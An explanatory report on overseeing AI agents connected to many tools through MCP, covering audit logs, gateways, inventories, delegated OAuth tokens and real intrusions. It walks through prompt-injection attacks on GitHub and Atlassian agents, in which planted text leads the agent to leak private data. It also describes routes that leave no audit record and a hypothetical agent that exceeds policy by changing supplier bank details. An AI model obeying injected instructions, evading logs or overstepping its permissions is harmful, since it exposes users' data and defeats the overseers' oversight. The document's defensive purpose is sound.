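# Governing and Monitoring AI Agents That Work Across Many Tools

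## What agents, tools and connections are, and what records they leave

An AI agent is a computer system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. The model can draft an email by itself, but to send it the agent needs a tool, which is an outside service or function that the agent can call, such as a file store, a customer database or a chat system. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts tools by what they let an agent do: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file or transferring money.

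An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When assigning a task, the principal also gives the agent some authority, such as the right to open certain files. This grant is called a delegation. A delegation can cover many actions over hours or days, and the agent can pass part of it to sub-agents, which are other agents it starts to do some of the work.

Governing agents means deciding what they may do and enforcing those decisions, while monitoring them means keeping track of what they do. Organisations already do both for their staff, largely with permissions and audit logs (records of who did what to which resource, and when). This is harder with agents because one short request can set off actions in several systems, each with its own log.

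### One request, step by step

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, give an invented case that makes the difficulty concrete. An employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the company's fourth-quarter sales. Behind the scenes the assistant goes round a loop, which Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, describe in general terms:

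1. The software around the model, known as the host, fetches a list of the available tools. Each entry has a name and a specification of the inputs that the tool accepts, usually with a description in ordinary language. The host gives the list to the model along with the employee's request.
2. The model produces a tool call: the name of one tool and the arguments to pass to it. Here it names the file store and the spreadsheet of sales data.
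3. The host sends the call. The model never touches the file store itself; it only produces the text of the request.
4. The tool does the work and returns a result, which the host adds to the material in front of the model. The model then produces either another call or a final answer.

In the sales case, the loop runs four times. The agent reads the spreadsheet, searches the customer system for customer segments, reads a table of staff pay, and posts a detailed breakdown to a chat channel that much of the company can read.

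Suppose the employee is a manager whose account can open all of these sources and post in that channel, and the agent works with the account's permissions. Every step then passes its access check. But the employee asked for a sales summary, and Mishra and Sharad class the reading of the pay table as an expansion of scope. They don't say whether any pay figures ended up in the chat message, which the company would want its records to show.

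Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance, either. An ordinary automated report runs the same steps every quarter, so an administrator can review them once. An agent may take different steps each time it gets the same request, so a review of one run is weak evidence about what the agent will do in the next.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Before there was a common standard, developers generally wrote separate code to connect each AI application to each service. Ten applications and twenty services could need as many as 200 connectors. If all of them follow one protocol, each application and each service needs to support it only once, which requires 30 implementations.

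The AI company Anthropic released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. It is an open standard that specifies how an application requests a list of available tools, how tools are described, and how calls and results are sent. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Inside the host, a separate small component called a client handles the connection to each server. If the file store, customer system, pay system and chat system each have their own server, the sales assistant needs four clients.

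A call is a short message. The sample call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement contains a request for a tool named "search" to look for "otters", the protocol version, and the calling application's name and version. It doesn't identify the person who made the original request or link the call to the previous one. Servers can also require credentials, which identify an account but not the task the call is part of.

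Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's original design assumed one application connecting to a program on the same computer. Companies have since put MCP servers behind load balancers and across several cloud regions, so the July 2026 revision removed the protocol's built-in sessions. It also began retiring MCP's own logging feature. An optional extension lets administrators connect staff to servers through a company's central sign-on. None of this requires a tool's operator to keep a particular audit log, or to keep it for any length of time.

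Agents can also reach services without MCP. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool with the user's login, or by running code that holds an access token. Access to the same file can therefore leave quite different traces depending on the route the agent used.

### The records a task leaves

The Model Context Protocol architecture documentation sets out a deliberate separation. The full conversation stays with the host, each server receives only the context it needs, and no server should have a view into another. For privacy this is clearly right, since the operator of the chat system has no business with the pay table. The price is that no tool's operator holds the whole story. For the sales request, the records might look like this:

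| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log, kept by the host | The employee's wording, the calls the model produced, the results that came back | What a service did internally after a call arrived; anything the developer chose not to save |
| A gateway's log, if the company runs one | The time, tool and account for each call that passed through, and whether the call went ahead | Calls that took another route; why the model produced a call |
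| The file store's log | That the account opened the sales spreadsheet | What became of the contents |
| The customer system's log | That the account ran a search | That the search served a sales summary |
| The pay system's log | That the account opened the pay table | That a chat message followed |
| The chat system's log | The message, its time and its channel | Which files the message drew on |

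The agent's log is the most detailed of these records, and in a simple case it may be enough. However, Mishra and Sharad note that the products developers use to record an agent's steps typically cover a single application stack, so work passed to a sub-agent in other software can go unrecorded. The log also comes from the system being examined, so a fault or attacker that affects the host may make the log wrong in the same places as the agent's behaviour.

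A gateway is a checkpoint between agents and tools, where software can record, allow or refuse calls. Because the gateway is separate from the agent, its log is a second record of the same events, but it covers only traffic that passes through the gateway. If the agent opens the pay table by running code with a stored access token, over a connection that bypasses the gateway, the log will have no entry for the read. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their gateway gives no direct signal of such a bypass. An investigator could at best notice that expected entries are missing.

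The tools' own logs are the most direct record of an event. The pay system's entry is good evidence that an employee's account opened the table, but it may not show whether the employee or an agent did so, because an agent working through that account can leave the same entry. Mishra and Sharad observe that ordinary logs often have no stable agent identity across tools, so an analyst has to work out which agent acted from tool-specific details.

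Three logs can help establish whether pay data reached the channel. The chat log contains the text of the message, if the company retains it, and the pay log records that the pay table was read. Only the agent's log shows both events in one sequence, and even a complete agent log proves only that the pay table was among the model's inputs when it wrote the message. A figure in the message that appears only in the pay table is strong evidence that pay data reached the channel, but if the message contains an average that the model could have worked out from either source, the records may not settle the question.

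### Observability, auditing and enforcement

Observability, auditing and enforcement need different mechanisms, though writing on this subject often conflates them. Observability is the ability to tell from the records what happened. Auditing is checking what happened against a standard, such as a law, a contract or a company's own rules. Enforcement is stopping actions that the rules do not allow, ideally before they take effect.

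In the sales case, observability would let the company establish that one request led to those four actions. An auditor would then compare the actions with a rule, such as one that pay data may go only to the personnel department. Without a rule, the auditor would have a complete history but no standard to judge it by. Enforcement would mean that software held back the chat message or the reading of the pay table. To do this, the software needs a policy, which is a rule precise enough for a program to apply to a tool call. It must also intercept the call before it runs, because a log that arrives afterward is too late to stop it.

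Enforcing access rules and recording what agents do are separate jobs, and doing one well does not make up for the lack of the other. The access controls in the example all worked as designed, but the company still has a question to answer about what its agent did. Mishra and Sharad argue more generally that organisations need to account for what agents do with their authority even where enforcement is correct. They present their own system only as a means of observability, and rely on other controls to make agents use the gateway. Conversely, if a gateway blocks calls but keeps no record, nobody can check afterwards whether its rules were too loose, or so strict that staff found a way round them.

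Vendors distinguish the three jobs less carefully. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) describes observability as understanding which agents exist, who owns them, what systems and data they touch, and how they behave. But its list of capabilities for "true observability and governance" also includes access control and protection against attacks. Buyers have reason to ask which of the three jobs a product labeled "observability" does.

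### How many agents and connections are in use

The most commonly quoted figures are download counts. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits, the packages programmers use to build MCP clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion downloads in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the monthly figure at over 400 million, four times as high as earlier in the year.

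That growth is fast, but downloads don't measure deployment. Stein, who used download counts for MCP servers to study how people use agents, treats them only as a rough proxy. They count installations, not tool calls. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine can add to the total each time, while a person who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot adds nothing. Downloads of development kits are an even less direct measure of use, since a programmer can download a kit and never finish a server.

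Counts of published servers have a different flaw, in that they seem to depend on how the researchers count. Tang and colleagues gathered 368,754 listings from 17 online marketplaces, which left 124,267 distinct projects after they removed duplicates and dead entries. They extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code. Stein's collection, which ran to February 2026, has 177,436 tools. Most of that gap probably reflects method rather than a few months' growth, because Stein kept only servers that showed some sign of interest from other users and described their tools in their documentation. The two studies also disagree on what the tools are for. Stein puts 67% of them in software development and related computing work, whereas Tang and colleagues place 85% outside software development. The studies used different classification schemes, and both figures deserve caution. Published code also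 may not be running anywhere.

Internet scans find running MCP servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. Padilla's own tests in July confirmed 640 servers, and 41.6% of those confirmed in one round were gone by the next, three days later. These scans cannot reach servers inside company networks, where most of the activity may be. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that companies' internal MCP servers are used more than public ones.

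Measures based on use are better, though each comes from a single company. Microsoft found that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents in November 2025. "Active" meant in production, with at least one exchange with a user or one autonomous run in the past 28 days. That threshold is low, and the count covers only agents from two of Microsoft's own products, so it shows that agents are widespread among large firms but is weak evidence of how much they do. A year later Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for managing them, but an agent can be registered without ever running.

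The evidence is thinner for connections than for agents. Anthropic lists over 950 MCP servers in the directory for its assistant Claude and says that millions of people use them every day. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in the MCP project's July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month. This is one firm's remark in a promotional post, and its customers are mostly engineers. But it is more telling than the directory figures because it counts work that agents did on a live service, which no download figure does. Similar figures from file stores, payroll systems and chat platforms, with reads and changes counted separately, would give a far better idea of how much agent activity there is to oversee.

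## Why each added tool raises the need for oversight

The company is worried about how the sales assistant combined two of its four tools. The agent read the pay table and then posted to a channel that much of the company can read. Without the chat tool, it could have shown pay figures only to the manager who asked, who is allowed to see them. It would have had no pay figures to post if it had not been connected to the pay system. The risk therefore began when the administrator connected the second of these two tools, whichever it was. Because a new tool can combine with every tool already in place, the work of oversight can grow faster than the number of tools.

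### The arithmetic

Data can pass from any tool to any other, because each tool's result enters the model's context and the model can copy from its context into a later call. With *t* tools there are *t*(*t* − 1) ordered pairs, since any of the *t* tools can supply the data and any of the other *t* − 1 can receive it. Each direction counts separately because pay figures in the chat system are a different problem from chat messages in the pay system. Adding a tool to an agent that already has *t* creates 2*t* new pairs, one in each direction for every existing tool, so the second tool adds two pairs and the eleventh adds 20.

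Translations between log formats multiply in a similar way. If every tool has its own log format, converting directly between any two requires a translation for each pair, or 45 for ten tools. Converting every log into one shared format requires only ten.

Each added tool also makes a gap in the records more likely. If each tool has a 95% chance of recording its part of a task, independently of the others, the chance that ten tools all record their parts is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

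| Tools | Ordered pairs | Translations between every two log formats | Translations into a shared format | Chance of a complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 90 | 45 | 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 380 | 190 | 20 | 36% |

The 0.95 figure is an assumption, chosen to show the effect of multiplying. For 95% of ten-tool tasks to have a complete record, each tool would need to record its part about 99.5% of the time.

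### Where the counts overstate the problem

Most of the 380 ordered pairs among 20 tools will never carry data, and much of what the others carry will be harmless. A more useful count covers only the paths that could expose restricted data. Call a tool a source if it holds restricted data, and an outlet if an agent can use it to put data where the wrong people may read it. The number of risky paths is roughly the number of sources times the number of outlets. The sales assistant has three sources and one outlet, so three of its twelve ordered pairs deserve attention. Adding another database would raise that to four, while adding an email tool instead would raise it to six. Among 20 tools, 19 sources and one outlet give 19 paths, but ten of each give 100. The number grows steeply mainly when agents gain new ways to send data as well as new data to read, and a company can slow that growth by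 letting few agents send data.

Some agents do little except read data. An Amazon team uses one to diagnose faults in the systems behind its coding product Kiro, and Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. The team regards these as safe and reversible, which leaves about one call in 32 to hold for further checks. That is manageable, but the figure comes from a single team and a job that consists largely of looking things up. Reads also carry risks. A read doesn't change the tool's own data, but every read brings in text that someone else may have written, and some reads send data out. For example, a search sent to an outside service reveals the search terms to whoever runs the service.

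A company can write one rule to cover many pairs of tools instead of a separate rule for each pair. For example, a rule that pay data may go only to the personnel department covers every tool the agent can send data through, including any added later. But someone must classify each new tool correctly, and the software that applies the rule must track what the agent has read earlier in the task, since a chat message alone may not show where its figures came from.

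A shared protocol such as MCP reduces only the engineering work of building connectors, which grows with agents plus tools instead of agents times tools. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, points out that MCP has no built-in standards for tracing and logging, so ten services behind MCP servers may still write ten kinds of log. A common format would make the entries easier to compare, but it is provably impossible to tell from standard logs which delegation an action belonged to. There are also as many paths for data as before, and people will probably connect more tools now that doing so is easier.

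The 60% figure assumes that records fail independently, which is doubtful. If one gateway writes all ten records and fails 5% of the time, the chance of a complete record is 95% however many tools there are. Depending on how the failures are related, the chance for ten tools can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It falls to 50% only if no two gaps ever occur in the same task, so that the ten 5% chances add up. The 60% figure is therefore near the low end of the range. But a single gateway carries a different risk, because when it fails, the investigator loses all ten records at once.

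Keeping a second record of each step makes unrecorded steps much less likely. If the agent's log and the tool's own log each miss 5% of steps independently, both miss the same step only once in 400 steps, and the chance of having at least one record for every step of a ten-tool task rises to about 97.5%. This holds only if no single fault affects both logs.

Real gaps in audit logs may not be random. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents, reportedly let users obtain summaries of files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft reportedly fixed it on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also describes a way to have Copilot open a stored file and use its contents while leaving a gap in the audit record.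 Random failures will usually hide routine activity, but a gap that a user can cause at will is likely to hide what an investigator is looking for, and a probability of failure for each tool doesn't capture that difference.

After these corrections, the need for oversight still grows with each tool, though usually much more slowly than *t*(*t* − 1). Someone has to check each new source against the existing outlets, and each new outlet against the existing sources, which an approval process that reviews tools one at a time doesn't do. Each new tool also adds a system whose records an investigator must obtain and match to the rest.

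### Harmless steps that do harm together

The combination in the sales case came about by accident, but an outsider can also cause one on purpose, without any access to the company's systems. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data in a single stream, and nothing reliably marks the text of an email or web page returned by a tool as data rather than instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the agent is likely to read, and the model follows them as if they came from its principal. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never contacts the agent.

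*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in public or private repositories. The user connects the agent through GitHub's official MCP server and asks it to look at the open issues (bug reports and requests) in a public repository. Anyone may file an issue, and one contains planted instructions. The agent reads it, fetches material from the user's private repositories, and publishes some of it in the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move abroad.

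All of those calls were within the user's permissions. Nobody had tampered with the MCP server, and Invariant Labs stresses that GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching the server. The application asked the user to confirm each call by default, but the researchers note that many people choose to allow all calls and then stop watching. Invariant Labs sells tools for detecting such attacks, and its single demonstration, using a model from May 2025, shows that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeds or how later models respond. Still, the weakness comes from how the parts are combined, so a better-behaved model reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

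The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) warns that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a means of sending information out. An administrator connecting a new tool can check which of the three the agent already has. The GitHub case also shows that counting services can understate the risk. One MCP server supplied all three because GitHub holds private code, accepts text from strangers, and can publish content to the world. An agent with ten internal databases and no outside contact may need less supervision than an agent with that one connection.

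The GitHub agent was also what computer security specialists call a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The agent could open private repositories that the attacker could not. The research team Cato CTRL demonstrated the same kind of attack against the MCP server of Atlassian, a maker of workplace software. As Willison summarised it in June 2025, an outsider files a support ticket containing planted instructions, and an employee then uses an AI feature that processes the ticket. The AI follows the instructions with the employee's privileges and can put internal data in the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

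An ordinary access check does little against this, because it tests whether the account may open a file, which it may, and not whose purpose the action serves. Sudeep Goswami, who runs the software company Traefik Labs, makes a similar point in an interview for *AI governance shifts toward provable control* (Nashawaty, 2026). He says credentials alone cannot settle whether an agent may take a particular action in a particular context. According to the article, each hand-over from one agent to another can also change what is authorised. A sub-agent that starts with all its parent's authority is a second deputy for an attacker to confuse. Goswami argues that authority should shrink at each hand-over, and his reasoning holds even though he has a product to sell.

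Checking the agent's answer is not much help either. The user in the GitHub case could have received an accurate account of the open issues while the leak took place in the same run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording and checking what agents do, explains that a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified. The survey also separates influence from support, because a tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it, as a planted instruction does. To find such an instruction afterwards, an investigator needs to see both the harmful call and what the agent read before it.

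### What the logs revealed in three incidents

Researchers carried out the GitHub and Atlassian attacks as demonstrations. In three incidents involving real customers, the weak point was the connection between services, and nobody had to mislead a model.

The smallest incident involved Asana, which makes project management software. It released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's projects and tasks to MCP users in another. Asana took the server offline at once and notified customers on 16 June, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Nudge Security. There was no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, but customers could not confirm this on their own because Asana held the relevant records, and they had to request the logs for their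 own users. Asana also asked them to review whatever they had recently obtained through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else. By then, an agent may already have put such data into a summary or another tool, and Asana's logs would be unlikely to show that.

The data theft through Salesloft's Drift was far larger. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. These connections use OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service act in another without the user's password. The Record reports that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025. It also reports the security firm Mandiant's finding that the intruder later reached Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' connection tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*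 (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August.

One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published an unusually exact account. Its timeline, in Cloudflare (2025), runs as follows (times are in UTC):

- **12 August, 22:14.** The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the stolen credential, and over the next days explores how it is organised.
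- **17 August, 11:11.** The attacker starts a bulk export, which takes the text of customer support cases in just over three minutes, and then deletes the export job to hide it.
- **20 August.** Salesloft cuts the connections between Drift and Salesforce for all customers and publishes a notice.
- **23 August.** Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare that it is affected.

Larsen and colleagues write that deleting the jobs left the logs intact. Cloudflare says the deletion concealed the primary evidence, but its staff could still use what remained to reconstruct the attack down to the second. They also searched the stolen text, found 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services, and replaced them.

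Cloudflare did not detect the theft on its own. It began responding only after a message from its suppliers, eleven days after the first login and six days after the export. The public notice of 20 August didn't help much because, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, it urged customers to renew the connection but gave no indication that anyone had already stolen tokens. Cloudflare later advised watching for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places, but conceded that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be difficult to capture. Companies with excellent records of their own networks could therefore easily miss a theft between two suppliers.

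The scale of the attack is in dispute. SC Media says it affected more than 700 organisations. That figure seems to come from Larsen, whom Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes as saying that Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which is a weaker claim. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce spoke of only a small number of customer systems. Cloudflare, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate, wrote of hundreds. The list of affected connections grew on 28 August, when Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. A service that connects to many tools holds credentials for each of them, so one break-in can expose them all.

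The third case is a 2026 intrusion at Context.ai, which had released an office suite in June 2025 with AI agents that could act in users' other applications. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malicious software that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, hired investigators, notified one customer and shut the product down. Its *Security Update* (2026) explains that it did not learn until April that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens too. It learned this partly from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications.

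Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) describes how the attacker went from Context.ai to the employee's Google account, then to their Vercel account, and then to internal systems. There the attacker read settings that customers had stored without marking them as sensitive. Such settings often include passwords and keys. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers. It then searched more of its logs, including records of who had read stored settings, and found a few more affected customers, along with some compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the attack. It closed the incident in October.

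Vercel's logs were good enough to separate related break-ins from unrelated ones, but only within Vercel. The first investigation at Context.ai did not reveal that tokens had been taken, and evidence from the far end of the chain was needed to correct its findings. Neither company's records covered the whole route from the infected machine to the customers' settings.

### Connections that nobody listed

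All the counts so far depend on a company knowing how many tools its agents have. Vercel could hardly have counted Context.ai, since one employee had connected it with a few clicks. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes the wider pattern, in which employees' personal AI agents reach work applications through OAuth grants, passwords and API keys (secret codes that programs use to log in) but stay outside the consoles companies use to manage their official agents. The count of 50 million agents in Microsoft's register is therefore little help in estimating how many are missing from it.

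Some of these connections are easier to find than others. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so that administrators elsewhere could check whether anyone in their organisation had granted it access. Within minutes, a company could find a connection it had never approved. This check works because an OAuth grant records which application received it. It cannot find an agent that signs in with an employee's own password, because signing in that way creates no grant.

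## Knowing which agents exist and whom they act for

Vercel's notice allowed companies to search for one known application, but such a search helps only after someone has reported a problem. To find unapproved connections earlier, a company needs an inventory of approved agents and tools to compare with the connections in use. Its tools must also be able to recognise each agent. Otherwise an investigator may know that the sales assistant exists but be unable to tell which log entries it left.

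### What an inventory holds

The research site ABT Labs proposes that each agent's entry contain a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, a risk tier, the systems and MCP servers the agent may use, and a status such as active or suspended. A purpose, a version and an expiry date are worth adding, and tools need entries too. For the sales assistant and its chat tool, part of the inventory might look like this:

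| Field | Sales assistant | Chat tool |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of sales operations | Administrator of the chat system |
| Purpose | Summarise sales for managers | Read and post messages |
| Version | Model, standing instructions and host software | Server software and a fingerprint of its tool list |
| Permissions | Read sales and customer data; post in the managers' channel | Channels it can reach, and who can read them |
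| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews |

An auditor can compare an agent's recorded purpose with the logs and notice, for example, if an agent meant to summarise sales has read the pay table. The version matters because a new model may use the same permissions differently. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. An MCP server can start offering a new tool while keeping the same name and address, and a changed fingerprint would reveal that. A reviewer can use the recorded permissions of both agent and tool to check a proposed connection against the agent's existing sources and outlets.

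ABT Labs would give no credentials to an unregistered agent. This gives staff a reason to register their agents, but the rule covers only credentials that the company issues to agents, so someone still has to look for unregistered connections.

Besides checking OAuth grants, an administrator can collect the configuration files in which many desktop AI applications list their MCP servers, though only from work computers. Network logs show that a computer contacted the address of an AI service or MCP server, but encryption hides the calls themselves.

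Comparing two of these searches gives a rough estimate of how many connections both missed. Suppose a scan of configuration files finds 120 connections and a search of the network logs finds 100, with 60 on both lists. The company has found 160 different connections. The scan caught 60 of the 100 in the network logs, so if the two searches are independent, it probably caught about 60% of all connections. That puts the total near 200, with about 40 still unknown. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. Here the estimate is likely to be too low, because it doesn't account for connections that neither search could find, such as one on an employee's own phone.

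Even a complete inventory soon goes out of date. Owners change jobs, developers swap models, and administrators widen permissions to fix an urgent problem and forget to narrow them again. Public MCP servers can vanish within days, as Padilla's scans showed. Sub-agents may last only minutes, so it makes more sense to register each type once and record individual copies in the logs. Expiry dates help catch some of the other outdated entries. If nobody renews an entry, the agent loses its credentials and its users notice, though this occasionally interrupts useful work.

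### MoonPay's inventory

MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers, first controlled AI use through the browser. Employees then connected AI assistants directly to email, calendars and messaging systems through MCP. The security team had approved the assistants but had no reliable inventory of the MCP servers in use, and no audit trail of what agents did through them. This account comes from the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, a September 2026 post that MoonPay wrote with Speakeasy, a vendor whose product it had bought. Speakeasy is a member of the foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP.

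MoonPay tested Speakeasy's gateway for 30 days against success criteria it had written in advance, then deployed it across the company. The gateway ties each connection to the company's existing sign-on system and records users, prompts, tool calls and results. It blocks unapproved MCP servers by default, while its checks for sensitive data and destructive commands can run in a log-only mode first. Log-only mode lets a company see what staff legitimately do before a badly written rule interrupts them, but the checks don't block anything during that time.

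The deployment has covered more than 200 MCP servers, 60,000 agent sessions and 5,000 connections. These figures show how much the gateway covers, but not how complete the inventory is. MoonPay and Speakeasy don't say how many of the 200 servers were previously unknown, or how many connections still bypass the gateway. They list accurate detection of card and health data among the test criteria but give no accuracy figure. The most credible part of their account is the unflattering admission that a regulated company with a security team and working browser controls did not know what its approved assistants were connected to.

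An inventory also depends on how applications are identified. At first, the gateway had each AI application register separately with every server and receive a new identifier from each. When the MCP project deprecated that method, the gateway switched to identifying an application by the web address of a document that describes it. This identifier is the same on every server, and MoonPay uses it to keep a list of approved applications. But it identifies only the application, such as Claude or Cursor, and one application can run many agents.

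### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and separate identities

An agent can borrow its user's login, share a service account (an account for software rather than a person) with other agents, or have an identity of its own. If the manager in the sales case is called Ortiz, the pay system's log might contain one of these entries:

| Arrangement | Log entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
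| The agent uses Ortiz's login | "Ortiz opened the pay table" | Whether Ortiz or an agent did it |
| Many agents share an account | "AI-service opened the pay table" | Which agent did it, and for whom |
| The agent has its own identity and acts for Ortiz | "Sales-assistant, for Ortiz, opened the pay table" | Which request it was working on, and why it needed the table |

The entries in the file store, customer system and chat system differ in the same way. With a borrowed login, even the message in the chat channel appears to come from Ortiz.

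People commonly share their own logins with agents because it is convenient, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agent may also run on an employee's computer under that employee's account. In both cases the company loses non-repudiation, the ability to show that a person took an action they now deny.

A shared account doesn't implicate Ortiz, but it tends to accumulate permissions because it needs every permission that any of its agents needs. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a team connects through an existing account with broad powers. The agent places orders outside company policy and changes suppliers' bank details. Investigators have to piece together what happened from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, and no named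 person is responsible for the agent. Reusing an existing account in this way is a realistic shortcut. Microsoft reports already seeing abuse of shared secrets, such as API keys, in agent settings, but doesn't say how often.

A separate identity also allows a stricter access rule, under which an action may go ahead only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. Ortiz may open the pay table, but if the administrator has given the sales assistant access only to sales and customer data, the pay system refuses the assistant's request to open the table for Ortiz. The rule wouldn't block the sales assistant if it shared an account with another agent that needs the table, such as one that answers payroll questions.

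The smallest useful test of such a system has two users and two agents. *Agentic Security & Identity* (2026), from the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, runs this set-up on a computer cluster. There are four possible pairs of user and agent, but a log that identifies only the user, or only the agent, can separate them into just two groups.

Not every agent acts for a single person. An agent that runs every night has no user present, so Bradshaw wants each agent to have a named sponsor. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may also act for several principals within a single task. For example, when an assistant answers a question in a group chat, the cautious rule is to use only data that everyone in the group is allowed to see. That rule can make the assistant much less useful, because adding one member with few permissions restricts the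 answers for everyone.

### Delegated access, step by step

For an agent to act on a user's behalf under its own identity, it needs a credential that identifies both. OAuth has a standard way to create one, called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets many internet standards, published in 2020. In the sales case it could work as follows:

1. **Sign-on.** Ortiz signs in through the company's sign-on system, which gives the agent's software a signed statement of who Ortiz is.
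2. **Request.** The software sends that statement to an authorisation server, a service that issues access tokens. It adds a credential that proves the agent's own identity, and asks for permission to read sales data in the file store.
3. **Decision.** The server checks whether this agent may do this for Ortiz. If so, it issues a token that works only at the file store, only for reading sales data, and only for a short time, say ten minutes.
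4. **Use.** The agent presents the token with its call. The file store checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, and then returns the spreadsheet.

The core of the token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ortiz",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" },
  "aud": "file-store",
  "scope": "sales.read",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

Here "sub" (subject) identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the service that should accept the token, "scope" lists what the token permits, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The agent needs a separate token for the customer system, and the authorisation server can refuse to issue one for the pay system.

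The "act" field is optional, and without it a token looks as if Ortiz made the call directly. Even when the field is present, a service may not copy it into its log, because the standard covers only the token. A company can test for this before buying a tool by making one call through an agent and reading the resulting log entry.

Suppose the sales assistant starts a sub-agent to draw charts. It can send its own token and the sub-agent's credential to the authorisation server in exchange for a new token. The new token still has Ortiz as its subject, but the sub-agent is now the current actor, with the sales assistant nested inside as the previous one. A service that receives the token bases its access decision on Ortiz and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only.

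The authorisation server's rules determine whether a sub-agent's permissions are narrower than its parent's; the standard doesn't require it. The standard also doesn't stop the parent from handing over its own token, in which case the sub-agent's calls appear in the logs as the parent's. WorkOS, which sells sign-on software to developers, says tokens of this type handle one hand-over well but warns companies that rely on long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer". NIST points to a specification still in development, Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step.

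### Taking authority back

An administrator who discovers that the sales assistant is misbehaving can revoke its access, but this may not take effect immediately. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but these services will accept a revoked token until it expires. If tokens last ten minutes, an agent that makes a call every two seconds could make up to 300 more calls after its access is revoked.

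Alternatively, the service can check the token with the authorisation server on every call. Revocation then takes effect at once, but each call requires an extra request, and an outage at the authorisation server can halt every tool that depends on it. Shorter token lifetimes are a compromise, because the server can refuse each renewal. An eight-hour task needs 48 ten-minute tokens or 480 one-minute tokens.

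Sub-agents complicate revocation because each holds its own token. The token exchange standard leaves it to each implementation whether revoking a parent's token also revokes the tokens derived from it. To stop a whole task at once, a company needs an authorisation server that records which tokens were derived from which. Even then, revocation only prevents further calls, so any pay figures that have already reached the model's context or the chat channel stay there.

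Short lifetimes also limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. But the bulk export from Cloudflare's Salesforce system took just over three minutes, so a ten-minute token would have lasted long enough for that. The intruder would have needed to keep collecting new tokens from Drift to carry out the five days of exploration that came before.

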